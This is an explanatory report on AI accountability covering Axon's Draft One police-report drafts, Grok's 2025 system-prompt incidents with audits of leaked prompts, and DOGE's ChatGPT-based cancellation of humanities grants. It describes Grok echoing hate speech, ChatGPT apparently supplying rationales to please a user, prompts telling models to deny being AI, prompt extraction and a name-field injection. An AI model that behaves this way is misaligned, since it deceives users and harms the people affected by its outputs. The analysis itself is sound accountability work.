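Along with the transcript, the model receives standing instructions from Axon on how to write a police narrative. Axon's product manager told Police Magazine that the company wants the model to stick to the facts in the audio and has turned its "creativity" down to zero. That presumably means the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, which makes drafts more consistent but not necessarily true. In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the department's report-writing software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

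The wording of such instructions is usually secret. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams said that vendors hide it from police departments, officers and the public. Vendors regard the instructions as intellectual property. Adams thought the secrecy was hard to defend for a document that can help send someone to prison.

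The instructions may also differ between departments. Axon describes a feature that compares an agency's drafts with its finished reports and learns style and formatting rules from the changes officers repeatedly make. Axon can review the rules before the agency gets them. The company says they cover recurring edits and not content, but style and content may be hard to separate, since habitually replacing "said" with "admitted" could pass for a style edit even though it changes the meaning.

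Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that a vendor selling other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment. A report might leave out a device or make it look good. This is an argument about incentives. To know whether any vendor had acted on them, a reviewer would need to see the model's instructions and probably test the model too.

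### Drafts that disappeared

In July 2025 the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published an investigation of Draft One based on public records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that the software did not keep the first draft or any later version. The draft was gone once the officer had copied the text and closed the window, so nobody could tell afterwards which sentences came from the model.

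The remaining logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. A department could not export a list of all its Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each of these reports, so it was able to find more than 3,000 by searching for the words "Draft One". The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such rule and told EFF that they could not produce a list. Axon tracked the reports internally and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

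An Axon product manager had explained the deletion at a public roundtable by saying that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes a company statement saying that Draft One matches existing practice, in which police keep only the final, approved report, and that officers remain responsible for every word.

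Axon is right that nobody keeps the sentences an officer types and deletes, but every sentence in an ordinary report comes from the officer, who can be questioned about it. Draft One writes some of the sentences itself, and the officer may not remember which. EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether, but its account of the missing drafts rests largely on Axon's own statements. The feature that learns from officers' edits suggests that Axon now keeps some drafts at least long enough to compare them with the final reports.

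### California's SB 524

California's governor signed a law on such reports, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The California Public Defenders Association had sponsored the bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, places four main duties on police agencies:

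- The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least who used the AI and which footage went into the report.

The March 2025 version of the California bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. Under the final law, an officer who generates a second draft has to keep only the first, even if the report is based on the second. The law also provides that a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, which presumably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to present the model's words as the officer's earlier version of events.

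Adams thought the disclosure rule changed little, because commercial vendors already offered similar disclosures. The contrast between Palm Beach and Lafayette suggests that requiring departments to use them makes a difference. The rule on first drafts changes more, because Draft One, as EFF described it, could not comply, so California departments needed a modified or different product.

There is little public evidence of how the law has worked since January. The law sets no penalty and doesn't require agencies to report compliance, so the main check may be defence lawyers who ask for a draft and find that the agency hasn't kept it. The law has not ended interest in these tools. San Diego's police department made the news earlier in 2026 for banning AI-written reports, but on 31 July it asked vendors for information about a tool to help officers write them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police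 Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The department estimated the contract at $500,000 to $3 million.

Utah's approach is narrower. EFF described the state's bill as requiring disclosure when AI had generated a report. Disclosure gives a defendant reason to ask questions, but without the AI draft there may be no record that can answer them. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further than either state by refusing to accept AI-assisted narratives.

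### Time saved and accuracy lost

Axon promoted Draft One with a claim by the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to the Proof News podcast *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. In *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found no gain in speed. About half the officers who had used the tool still believed that it saved them time, Adams said in the podcast. The department decided not to buy Draft One, which would have taken about 11% of the money left after paying staff.

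Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped the tool after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved, EFF reported. Results look better for another tool, which officers in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) said saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42%. Given what happened in Manchester, that estimate needs checking against time stamps. Experts in the same study compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones were written with the tool. The reports written with it scored significantly higher on two of six ratings.

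The evidence on quality is less favourable for Draft One. Adams and his co-authors gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 experienced supervisors, who didn't know which ones had involved AI. Overall quality showed no clear difference, but the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The ACLU quotes Adams's estimate that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. The result could be due to chance, since accuracy was one of several ratings and the difference was only moderately significant (p = 0.038), although all the ratings differed in the same direction. The accuracy rating also measures how accurate the reports seemed to the supervisors, not whether they matched the footage.

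The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports had involved AI, and approved about 22% of each kind. A prosecutor or judge is unlikely to do better, so any use of a model to write part of a report has to be on record.

Newer models may make fewer mistakes than the 2024 version of Draft One, but working out who said what is still difficult. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four AI systems on 27 public British body-camera recordings, chosen as a stress test. The system that did best on most measures attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker.

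### What a useful record contains

Earlier demands for traceability concerned code, data and versions, as when the Chicago police kept replacing the models they used to predict shootings. The same demands apply to Draft One, but the record must also include the instructions Axon gives the model, because a new sentence in them could change thousands of reports while the model stays the same.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a running log that links technical changes to the people who approved them. In one scenario, which closely resembles Draft One, a hospital uses a model to draft notes that doctors must check, and later discovers that some patients' follow-up care was delayed. To find out whether the drafts contributed, the hospital needs to know which model version and prompt templates were active, and how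 often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged.

Applied to a police report, the proposal gives roughly this list:

| Item in the record | What a reviewer can learn | Does SB 524 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether an update could explain an error | No, only the name of the program |
| Full instructions, including the agency's rules and the officer's selections | What the model had to emphasise or leave out | No |
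| Input | Whether the transcript matches the recording | The agency must identify the footage but need not keep the transcript |
| First output | Which words came from the model | Yes |
| Human edits | What the officer changed, and when | Only by comparing the first draft with the report |
| Sign-off | Who vouched for the result | Yes |

The records should list edits separately, because a signature is weak evidence that anyone has read the text closely. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study in which people tested AI systems and reported problems, participants submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Police officers have more at stake and may be more careful, but a department can't know whether they are without keeping the drafts.

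The log should also record decisions about the tool. If a department extends Draft One from minor incidents to serious crimes, a reviewer should be able to see who allowed it and why. Ojewale and colleagues make later tampering detectable by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. Someone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain, so they suggest storing copies of the hashes with an outside service.

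No single organisation holds everything on the list. The police have the footage and the final report, Axon has the instructions, and the model's provider may know most about the model version. The log therefore needs identifiers that all of them use. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to share its files could publish a signed reference to them. An auditor could then check that any files the company later produces match that reference.

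### A disputed "yeah"

Suppose police stop a car and find pills in a bag. According to the report, the driver admitted the bag was hers. In the recording, an officer says, "So this is your bag", and somebody says "yeah" while two other people are talking. The report could include the admission because the transcript attributed the passenger's "yeah" to the driver, because the model turned a vague "yeah" into an admission, or because the officer added the sentence himself.

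Even without a record of the drafting, the defence lawyer can play the audio in court and dispute the sentence, as with any police report. She can also ask the officer where the sentence came from. But a year later he may not remember, particularly if he read the report instead of writing it, and he can blame the software whether or not it was at fault.

With the full record, she can find out where the admission came from. If the draft records only that someone answered "yeah", the officer turned that into an admission, and she can question him about it. If the draft contains the admission, she can check whether the transcript names the wrong speaker. The log might also show that the officer signed 40 seconds after the draft appeared. If the instructions required the model to state whether the suspect admitted each part of the offence, she has reason to suspect similar errors in other people's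 reports. If the old model is still available, an expert could run the transcript through it with and without that instruction.

The minimum record that SB 524 requires agencies to keep includes the first draft, but the law doesn't provide for giving drafts to the defence, so she might not obtain it. If she did, she could tell the officer's words from the software's, which is probably what matters most in a single case. The minimum record would not include the instruction, so a fault affecting hundreds of defendants could look like one odd sentence. Even the full record could not establish what the driver meant, or whether the officer sincerely remembered an admission.

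### The costs of keeping it

Storage is a small part of the cost. In a year-long London trial that Mustafa and Husain describe, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video. Even if people had talked without pause at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would take up less than a gigabyte. Staff time costs more, because someone has to answer requests for the records, find them and remove details about third parties. Axon's "disclosure headaches" are real work, though much of it is giving defendants evidence about their own cases.

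Privacy is harder to protect. Body-camera transcripts contain what victims, children and neighbours said in distressing situations, and each extra copy can leak. SB 524 bars vendors from selling or sharing the data but lets them access it for purposes as broad as "system refinement". Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata instead of full text where possible, and recording who looks at the logs. For police reports, metadata alone would be close to what Draft One already kept in 2025, and the defence lawyer in the example could do little with it, so agencies need to keep the full text, with tight limits on who can read it.

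The case for keeping full text is much weaker for ordinary chatbot use. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a defendant may ask about a plea offer. If providers had to keep every prompt for possible later review, they would build an archive that police, employers in lawsuits and hackers would want to search. Even inside a police department, a log of every keystroke could be used to monitor officers' work habits. California's duty to keep records applies only when someone uses AI to create an official report, which seems about the right limit.

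## Grok's changed instructions and an audit of 88 products' system prompts

Axon keeps the instructions for its report-writing model secret, so outsiders can't tell when they change. Twice in two months in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI blamed changes to its chatbot Grok's instructions after Grok posted extremist material. Researchers have since started to collect and grade the system prompts of commercial products, mostly from leaked copies.

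### The changes of May and July 2025

Grok has its own app and also replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. Its prompt had already caused trouble in February 2025, when it was publicly readable and users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company reverted the change once people pointed it out. He took the correction as a sign that the system was working, which was true in that instance.

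At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt on X so that it gave a set response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even in replies to unrelated questions (The Decoder, 2025). Users noticed, and the problem lasted a few hours. xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its internal policies and core values. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, according to the statement quoted by VentureBeat. It also promised round-the-clock monitoring and extra checks on employees who edit prompts. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the company did not explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access, or why nobody at xAI noticed at first.

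Over the 4 July weekend xAI updated Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July the bot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, according to CBS News, said that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. xAI deleted posts and paused the bot's replies that evening.

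Anyone who had read the published prompt had an obvious suspect. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that the "politically incorrect" line was to blame, along with one telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. An update late on 7 July had pulled a set of old instructions back into the bot's prompt, and it was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said it had tested which lines caused the behaviour, partly by removing some and comparing the results. It blamed three, which Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* reproduces:

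- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should pick up a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

xAI's explanation was that these lines made the bot put engagement ahead of its values and echo any hate speech already in the thread. The first line was missing from every version of the prompt on GitHub, Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Two months after xAI promised openness, the public was reading one text while the bot was running another.

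### What outsiders could establish

The actor is easier to identify here than in most cases, because xAI trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the bot. The company still blamed a newcomer in February, an unnamed person in May and a piece of code in July, while Musk complained that the bot was too compliant with users. xAI had to account for one version of a prompt, which was in force for hours. The standard was the company's own policies and values. This was an awkward standard because xAI had just told Grok not to avoid political incorrectness.

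The forum consisted mainly of users and journalists, who could see what Grok posted but not the prompt behind it or the tests that led xAI to its three lines. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that the prompt alone explained the posts, because a small edit does not make other companies' models praise Hitler. xAI had said that the fault was independent of the underlying model. Both could be partly right, since a line may cause harmful output only in a model whose training left it susceptible. An auditor with access to the old prompt and the model could have tested this by giving the same three lines to several models.

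xAI apologised, removed the old code and published a new prompt. Turkey restricted Grok, but for insulting its president. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it in January 2026, over sexualised deepfakes. For the changed instructions themselves, the clearest consequence was bad press, which is enough for Bovens but is a light one for a company of this size. A court in Shanghai went much further in another case, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AISPA*. It sentenced two developers to prison after finding that they had written and modified system prompts to get around the ethical limits of an AI companion app and produce prohibited content for profit.

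It is hard to establish whether, since July 2025, xAI's published prompts have matched the ones it runs. In August 2025, prompts for some of Grok's optional personas leaked, including one that told it to act as a "crazy conspiracist". In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts for its products, including the bot on X. But in April 2026 Willison wrote, on the page *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products. Both statements can be true only if xAI had stopped publishing or fallen behind in between. In July 2026 xAI released the code of its programming tool Grok Build, including its prompts. Willison (2026) was somewhat surprised to find that one of them tells the model not to reveal the prompt's contents.

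Asking a chatbot for its system prompt is an unreliable way to check it. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy could not get it to show its prompt. Someone else got it to produce a text, but Willison thought the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search. At the time xAI updated its GitHub page by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. That would prevent honest mistakes like the one in July, but to rule out deliberate misreporting, xAI would need something like the cryptographic proofs that tie a response to a committed prompt.

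### The same fact in a different place

xAI's experiments on its own prompt are private, but Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, ran public ones on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wanted to know whether a fact about the user has a different effect when it stands in the system prompt, where the deployer writes, than when the user mentions it. The facts were membership of one of 50 groups, such as Buddhists, socialists, union leaders or people with a chronic illness.

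In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 kinds of user. Software then scored how negative each description was. If a model's description of centrists scored 0.7 for one kind of user and 0.1 for another, the range for centrists was 0.6. Neumann and colleagues averaged these ranges over all the groups described, and subtracted the average with the fact in the user's message from the average with the fact in the system prompt:

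| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

A positive number means that descriptions varied more when the fact was in the system prompt. The difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is large on a scale from 0 to 1. It wrote that centrists often lack courage and conviction when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, but described them as people who draw on ideas from both sides when the user said he was a nationalist himself. Hints about the user's identity, such as a liking for choir performances, had a weaker effect (0.166 for the same model).

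The second experiment used 40 scenarios in which the model had to rank four cases for something scarce, such as a loan, a housing voucher or a transplant. The group membership belonged to the person asking for the ranking and had no bearing on the cases. The measure was Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

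This simple form applies when there are no ties. For the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user said he was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. Only B and C changed places among the six possible pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Gemini also switched to an imitation of Black American speech. On average, putting the fact in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those of a neutral prompt in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

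A bigger problem with the comparison is that the prompts differed in wording as well as position. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the group, while the system prompt named the group and told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction could well account for the scorn for centrists and the change of dialect. The study therefore shows that a plausible line in a deployer's prompt can shift descriptions and decisions a good deal, but it is weaker evidence that position alone does so. Testing the effect of position would require putting identical sentences in both places. All six models also date from 2024, so the effects may be quite different in size today.

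The result still matters for accountability because each organisation normally sees only its own layer of instructions. A deployer who discovers such a bias may be unable to tell whether its own instructions, another organisation's or the combination caused it. For example, Willison found that GPT-5 knew the current date even when a developer had supplied a different system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently adding text that the developer could not see.

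### Grading 88 prompts

Lin and colleagues audited system prompts rather than outputs, covering 88 commercial products (37 chatbots, 25 coding assistants, 9 autonomous agents, 5 search tools and 12 others). They marked sentences that protect users or work against them, and sorted them under eight headings, each tied to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The examples below paraphrase real prompts.

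| Dimension | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Never imply having a human body | Never admit to being an AI |
| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Skip a requested action that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Work personal information into answers without explaining where it came from |
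| Safety of actions | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command shows no result, assume that it worked |
| User agency | Do what the user asked and nothing more | Steer the conversation somewhere new and never close it |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above the user's wishes | Apply no limits to violent sexual fiction |
| Harm prevention | Respond to a user's distress before the request | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
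| Fairness and neutrality | Stay polite and neutral | Say anything, even if it is offensive |

A protective sentence scores +1 and a problematic one −1, and a sentence can count under several headings. Instructions that just make the product work, such as how to save a user's preferences, get no score. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed sentences and scores, six trained annotators then screened the proposals, and three experts made the final decision. A sentence counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed, because a wrong accusation could hurt a company.

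The abstract mentions 3,249 instructions, but the final data contain 2,420 scores for 1,818 passages. The larger number may refer to an earlier stage of the screening. Of the 2,420 scores, 2,346 are protective and 74 are problematic, and 34 of the 88 products (39%) have at least one problematic score. All but one product have at least one protective instruction, and 21 cover all eight headings. The most common problem concerned user agency and appeared in 18% of products, often because a coding assistant or agent was told to carry out its plan without asking first. Some customers presumably buy such tools because they act without asking.

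Companies' scores differed a lot. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective scores and 0.1 problematic ones, while those of Venice, which sells a lightly restricted chatbot, averaged 2.0 and 3.0. These totals favour long prompts. Between 2024 and late 2025, the average number of protective scores rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so the number of protective scores per 1,000 characters fell from roughly 1.7 to 1.3. An Anthropic model also did the first round of marking, which is slightly uncomfortable given that Anthropic came top, although people checked its work and could add what it had missed.

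The agreement between raters is weaker than it looks. All six annotators first labelled the same 20 passages, with a pairwise agreement of 0.933, and then each worked alone on a separate set of prompts. Twenty passages is a small sample, and it is unclear whether the figure corrects for chance agreement. In the final data, 97% of scores are protective, so two people assigning the two labels at random in those proportions would agree about 94% of the time.

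The experts also set aside 29 passages as a grey area. One barred the model from ending or suggesting ending the conversation, and others required it to avoid "woke" answers or to imitate a human as closely as possible. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such cases. When a system makes a defined decision, a law or benchmark supplies an outside standard, but general conversation has no such standard, so an auditor who calls an answer biased has to choose what to measure the bias against. Human rights supply a standard for a chatbot that lies about being a machine, but they help much less in deciding how politically blunt it should be, which was the issue in one of the lines xAI blamed.

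### Leaked copies and what they mostly contain

Lin and colleagues took all 88 prompts from six public GitHub collections of leaked or disclosed texts. People typically obtain such a text by talking a chatbot into repeating its instructions, and the model may invent part of what it repeats. The collectors told the researchers that they extract each prompt several times in separate conversations to check whether the result stays the same. The researchers looked for each prompt in the other five collections and found another version of 50 of them. Only 22 of those overlapped by more than 70%, and the other 38 prompts had no second copy. The amount of overlap doesn't prove whether a text is accurate. Companies revise prompts and some collectors leave out tool descriptions, which lowers the overlap, and collectors may copy from one another, which raises it.

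Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, had a better way to check whether leaked prompts are genuine, because their 407 prompts from 62 vendors include official versions that Anthropic published. They compared these with leaked versions for five Claude models. In four of the five pairs, between 76% and 94% of the official text, measured in five-word sequences, appeared verbatim in the leak, and in the fifth, 38% did. The leaks are therefore probably mostly genuine, at least for Anthropic.

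The official versions averaged 3,080 words, and the leaked ones averaged 20,215. Safety made up about 35% of the official text but 9% of the leaked text, while tool use made up 17% and 57%. Most of the missing text explains how to do things like search the web and edit files. But some safety text seems to be missing too, since 9% of 20,215 words is about 1,800 words, compared with roughly 1,100 in the official versions. The versions Anthropic publishes contain the core of its instructions but give a misleading idea of how much of the full text covers each topic.

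Across all 407 prompts, 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures, 12% with format and style, and 5% with safety. Even lines with words like NEVER or CRITICAL were about tools 11 times as often as they were about harmful content. These shares are rough because a simple program sorted the text, and an automated check found it was right on only 35 of 48 sample passages. But the gap between 58% and 5% is wide enough that it would remain even if many passages were missorted. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a system prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of values. An auditor may therefore have to find a harmful line among thousands of words about file formats.

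Leaks are a particularly bad guide to change over time. Anthropic added or removed about 1,300 words on average in its official Sonnet prompts from one release to the next. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, the figure was about 15,000, probably in large part because some leaks are more complete than others. An investigator using leaks to find out what a company changed on a certain night could easily mistake a more complete copy for a change in the instructions.

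### Reading a line and running it

xAI's three lines are a good test of grading by reading. An auditor would probably have marked the first one, about offending people. The other two ask a bot to match the tone of a conversation and to sound human and engaging, which is ordinary advice for social media. Lin and colleagues' method would most likely have given them no score, or at worst put the third in the grey area. Yet xAI blamed all three, and its explanation for the echoed hate speech was the harmless-looking line about tone. That line is dangerous only when the post it matches is hateful, and nothing in its wording points to this.

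The published scores for Grok show the same weakness. Lin and colleagues found no problematic instructions in the main chatbot's prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released within about two days of the MechaHitler posts. The score may be correct, but it covers a different prompt from the one used by the bot on X, and a good score for one product is weak evidence about another from the same company.

Prompts also contain instructions that can conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 prompts contain instructions to be both brief and thorough, and 85 contain instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These may be sensible rules for different situations, but only a test shows which one the model follows when both apply. In its instructions for the coding tool Codex, OpenAI tells GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly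 relevant. A reader can infer that the model tended to mention them, but not how often it did so or whether the rule stopped it.

It makes sense to read a system prompt first and use it to decide what to test. An auditor who sees the line about tone can give the bot a set of hateful threads, with and without that line in the prompt, and count the hateful replies. As in Facchini's audit, the calls take little time, so a company could run a test like this before releasing each new prompt. Outsiders can do so only in part, because they need the rest of the running prompt as well as the model.

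### Publish the prompt, or show it to an auditor?

Companies give two main reasons for keeping system prompts secret. One is security, since someone who knows the exact instructions may find it easier to write text that overrides them. In 2024 a researcher gave this concern some support by showing that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, which let an attacker plant instructions that took effect only for one named person. The other reason is competition. A good prompt takes work, and vendors do reuse each other's text. Half of the five-word sequences in a coding prompt from the Chinese company Tencent also appear in the prompt of a rival assistant, Cline.

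Secrecy doesn't seem to be a reliable defence. Most vendors in Patsakis and colleagues' collection that defend against manipulation do so only by telling the model not to reveal its instructions, and those instructions ended up in the collection anyway. This sample can't show how often secrecy succeeds, because it excludes prompts that never leaked. But a company that depends on nobody extracting its prompt is taking a considerable risk.

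The argument for publishing system prompts is that thousands of readers can spot problems in them. The best evidence is the February incident, when users found the line about Musk and Trump and xAI removed it. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok. In a survey that Lin and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts. But relying on readers has limits. In July, they studied the published text closely and still had no way of finding the lines that xAI later blamed.

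Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors for confidential review before release. The auditors would grade each prompt and issue a certificate or a list of repairs. The public would see which developers had a certificate but not the prompts themselves. This would address most concerns about security and competitors. Reviewers would also get authentic, current text instead of leaks, and they could ask for access to the model to run tests. The public would have to trust the auditors, which is a problem when the company being audited pays them.

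A review before release would not have prevented either Grok incident, because the harmful text was added to the prompt later. In May somebody changed the prompt in the middle of the night, and in July an update restored old lines. A certificate for a prompt is out of date after the next edit, whereas New York's bias audits may stay current for some months. Auditors would need a copy of every version as it goes live, with the time and the name of the person who approved it. Even then, they might have learned of the July change only after the bot had started posting, but nobody would have had to rely on xAI's account of the instructions afterwards.

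Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in their report on a model, along with the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse. This gives a regulator the text without publishing it. The code applies to companies that train models, so it doesn't cover the prompt that a bank or a police supplier adds when using one of those models.

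For those deployers, a prompt review is probably the easiest audit to start with, because a judge or a city council can read a prompt but not a model's weights. They can find an instruction to reject applicants who "did not cooperate" and ask who wrote it. If the deployer kept dated copies, they can also ask how the instruction was worded last March.

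## Humanities grants cancelled with a one-sentence ChatGPT prompt

In early April 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). President Trump had created DOGE that January to cut federal spending. The NEH is a federal agency that funds historical research, museum exhibitions, archives and similar work. The staff made their decisions with the help of a short ChatGPT prompt, and a federal judge in New York had its exact wording when she ruled on the case in May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

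### From a spreadsheet to 1,400 letters

The NEH normally takes a long time to review a grant application. Outside experts evaluate it, staff make a recommendation, a council of 26 private citizens advises, and the agency's chair decides. Cancellations were rare. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for roughly two decades, could recall only a couple, and in those cases the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

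In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology". NEH staff responded by rating every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and made lists of "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, notes on its case page for *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that he ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

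Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" In two further sentences, he told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. His spreadsheet of prompts and answers has about 1,160 rows. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

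ChatGPT was given only the descriptions. The two men looked at the description, the size of the grant and how much money was left to recover, but they did not open the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the descriptions thorough.

McMahon gives many examples of projects that ChatGPT classified as DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
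|---|---|
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced local officials |
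| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | The event affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Recognising their contributions is in line with DEI |

The first four have no obvious connection with DEI, while the last two at least concern minorities. ChatGPT answered "No" for a project in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would discuss war literature, giving as its reason that the project "focuses on veterans". The two veterans' projects resemble a pair in a correspondence audit, although they differed in more than ethnicity.

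McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is plausible, but she reports no test of it in her opinion. The words "at all" and the missing definition of DEI could explain many of the answers even if ChatGPT made no such inference. Someone could have checked by running the same descriptions again with a definition and a stricter question.

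Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale made clear that it had nothing to do with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, including editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

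The prompt was therefore only part of the decision rule. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so a "Yes" was enough to cancel it. DOGE also cancelled grants marked "No". McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because of the DEI label. DOGE cancelled the others because the agency had awarded them under President Biden, and McDonald testified that the aim was as clean a slate as possible.

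Fox sent the letters himself, from an address outside the agency's official channels, with McDonald's typed signature. One version said that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a historian who received it could not have known that a chatbot had classified her project, or that the classification made no sense.

### How the prompt reached the court

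Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and several grant recipients followed on 12 May. Judge McMahon soon combined the cases. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) dates the preliminary injunction to 6 August. The injunction suspended the cancellations and barred the government from spending the money on anything else. The court did not then know that ChatGPT had been used, and it knew little about DOGE's part in the decisions. McMahon did not yet think the plaintiffs were likely to show that DOGE had acted without authority.

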